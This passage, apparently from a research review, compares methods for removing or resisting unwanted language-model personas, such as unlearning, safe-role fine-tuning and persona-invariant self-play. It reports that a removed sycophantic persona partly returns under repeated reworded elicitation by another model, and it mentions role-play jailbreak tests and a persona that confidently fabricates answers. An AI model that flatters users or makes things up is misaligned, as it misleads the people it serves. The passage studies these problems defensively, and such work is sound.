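The method completely removed an impolite persona from all three models. A persona that confidently makes things up was harder to remove. Its removal scores were still high, from 75.5 to 94.2, but answer quality fell in Llama and Gemma.

The removed characters can partly return. When another model made five attempts to bring out Llama's sycophancy, rewording its prompt each time, the removal score fell from 99.5 to 75.5. In five-turn conversations, the score stayed at 94.5 or higher. A company can expect unlearning to make a character much harder to bring out, but can't assume that the character is gone.

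Here the loss of role fidelity is the purpose, so it matters how far that loss extends. The researchers tested the matched counterpart but no unrelated characters. A tutor model without a sycophantic persona might play a pirate as well as before, but it might struggle to play a fawning courtier in a history lesson, where flattery would be harmless.

### How the methods compare

| Method | What stays fixed | What varies in training | Unseen roles | Refusals | Role fidelity |
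|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam's identity training | Identity as an AI assistant | Questions and attempts to change the identity | No separate result | High, but mainly a product of separate safety training | No result |
| Synthetic Persona Pretraining | One character's values | The documents it comments on | Role-play attacks among the tests | Stronger, but easily lost in further training | Not tested |
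| Safe-role fine-tuning | One safe character | Questions and everyday situations | Role-play attacks among the tests | Stronger in most base models, mixed in post-trained ones | Not tested on other roles |
| Persona-invariant self-play | Response to harmful requests | Personas | Yes | Much stronger under attack, with more harmless requests refused | Almost unchanged |
| Persona unlearning | A useful counterpart | Questions and wording of prompts | New prompts for the same persona | Not tested | Low for the removed persona, mostly kept for the counterpart |

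Varying the role currently has better evidence than anchoring, mainly because Li and colleagues measured both safety under new personas and role-play quality in the same models. Research on anchoring has mostly tested whether the anchored character is safe, not what happens when the model plays another role, such as a pirate. The gap in evidence may narrow if someone runs both tests on an anchored model. Li and colleagues' models were small, and each already had a default persona, so their result doesn't show that varied roles can replace a default.

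The two strategies are compatible. SaRFT does something similar on a small scale by teaching a model one new character while keeping some of its answers close to the original model's. A tutoring company could keep a well-trained assistant as its default, train the refusals under many personas, and remove a sycophantic persona if pupils keep bringing it out. Each step can disturb the one before it, as the chemistry lessons did in Minder and colleagues' experiment, so the company would need to retest refusals, honesty and role-play after every change.
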